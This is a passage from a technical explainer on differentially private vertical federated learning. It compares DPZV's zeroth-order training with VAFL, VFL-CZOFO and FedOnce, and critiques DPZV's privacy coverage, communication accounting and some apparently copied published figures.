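The retailer then changes its weights by −η*gu*. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both at 0, and predicts their sum. Its loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and 1. With *u* = (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the two losses are 0.32 and 0.72, so *g* is −2. A step size of η = 0.1 moves both weights to 0.2. With *u* = (1, −1), the two losses would be equal, so *g* would be 0 and the weights would not change.

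These wasted steps slow the method. In DPZV's convergence bound, the number of iterations needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to the number of weights at the largest party.

The method suits differential privacy because the retailer chooses *u* at random, without looking at the data. *Private Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Tang, 2025) used the same property to train language models. Only the size of the step depends on the training data, so the noise has to protect one number instead of a whole gradient. The noise still disturbs all the weights, because the retailer multiplies it by *u*.

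In *A Unified Solution for Privacy and Communication Efficiency in Vertical Federated Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues reduce wasted steps with a method called VFL-CZOFO. It estimates how the loss changes with the embedding, which may have 128 entries, rather than with the weights, which are far more numerous. The retailer then trains its local model with the ordinary chain rule. Wang and colleagues also derive a privacy guarantee from the randomness of the estimate, without adding noise. DPZV's developers object that this built-in protection may be too weak for a required budget and that the parties cannot adjust it. In DPZV, the server clips each customer's loss difference, averages over the batch and adds normal noise with the standard deviation discussed above.

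The developers compared DPZV with VAFL, an asynchronous method that uses ordinary gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DPZV | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Digits, VAFL | 91.6 | 82.1 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DPZV | 46.8 | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VAFL | 43.7 | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| Amazon reviews, DPZV | 84.4 | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| Amazon reviews, VAFL | 85.8 | 69.7 | 60.3 |

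With a privacy budget of 1, DPZV lost two points of accuracy on the digits and VAFL lost more than 48. Much of this difference may come from DPZV leaving its embeddings unprotected. It uploads them unchanged and adds noise only to the server's reply, while VAFL adds noise to every embedding before upload.

The DPZV paper acknowledges that the server could attack the embeddings, but argues that existing attacks need access to the local model or to gradients. The search by Ye and colleagues needs neither. It works on embeddings from a single layer, and DPZV gives the server two slightly different sets of them. The privacy guarantee is more useful against the retailer, which sees only noisy averages and cannot read individual labels from them. If the noise is large enough for the stated privacy budget, the guarantee also covers the finished model, because its weights depend on the data only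 through noisy numbers.

Some of the published figures are also unreliable, probably because of copying errors. In at least one version of the results, DPZV scores 83.77 and 83.51 per cent at ε = 10 and ε = 1 on ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional objects, which is about four points better than without noise. Xie and colleagues report the same two numbers for VIMADMM on NUS-WIDE. The scores of an older zeroth-order method on the digits, 56.53 and 16.77, are also identical to those Xie and colleagues report for SplitNN.

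The claim that DPZV nearly halves communication depends on how communication is counted. For a batch of 128 customers and embeddings of 128 numbers, the comparison gives 65.5 kB up and 0.5 kB down for DPZV, against 65.5 kB each way for VAFL. However, 65.5 kB is the size of one set of embeddings, and computing a loss difference requires two. The figure probably averages the two sets over the two updates that follow each upload. Per upload, DPZV would then transfer about as much data as VAFL does in both directions combined, and the saving would depend on the second update contributing as much to training as the first.

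Unlike a local step that reuses an old message, the second update reduces privacy further because the server uses the data again to compute a new reply. If the retailer makes 10,000 updates from 5,000 uploads, the noise has to be large enough to protect 10,000 replies.

### Noise in the finished model

With FedOnce, reducing the number of exchanges does not reduce the noise. The parties add noise while training their models, so the privacy budget depends on how many training steps each company runs. On handwritten digits, accuracy is 81 to 83 per cent at ε = 2 and about 92 per cent without noise. The noise-free figure is below the 98.1 per cent mentioned earlier for the same data, so these tests presumably used a different network or training procedure.

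This budget covers only the finished model, so a retailer that also wanted a guarantee against the bank would have to add noise to the embeddings before sending them. With a single exchange, the retailer would need only a hundredth of the noise required for 10,000 messages about the same customer. The protocols of Jin and colleagues avoid even this noise but require a long secure computation.
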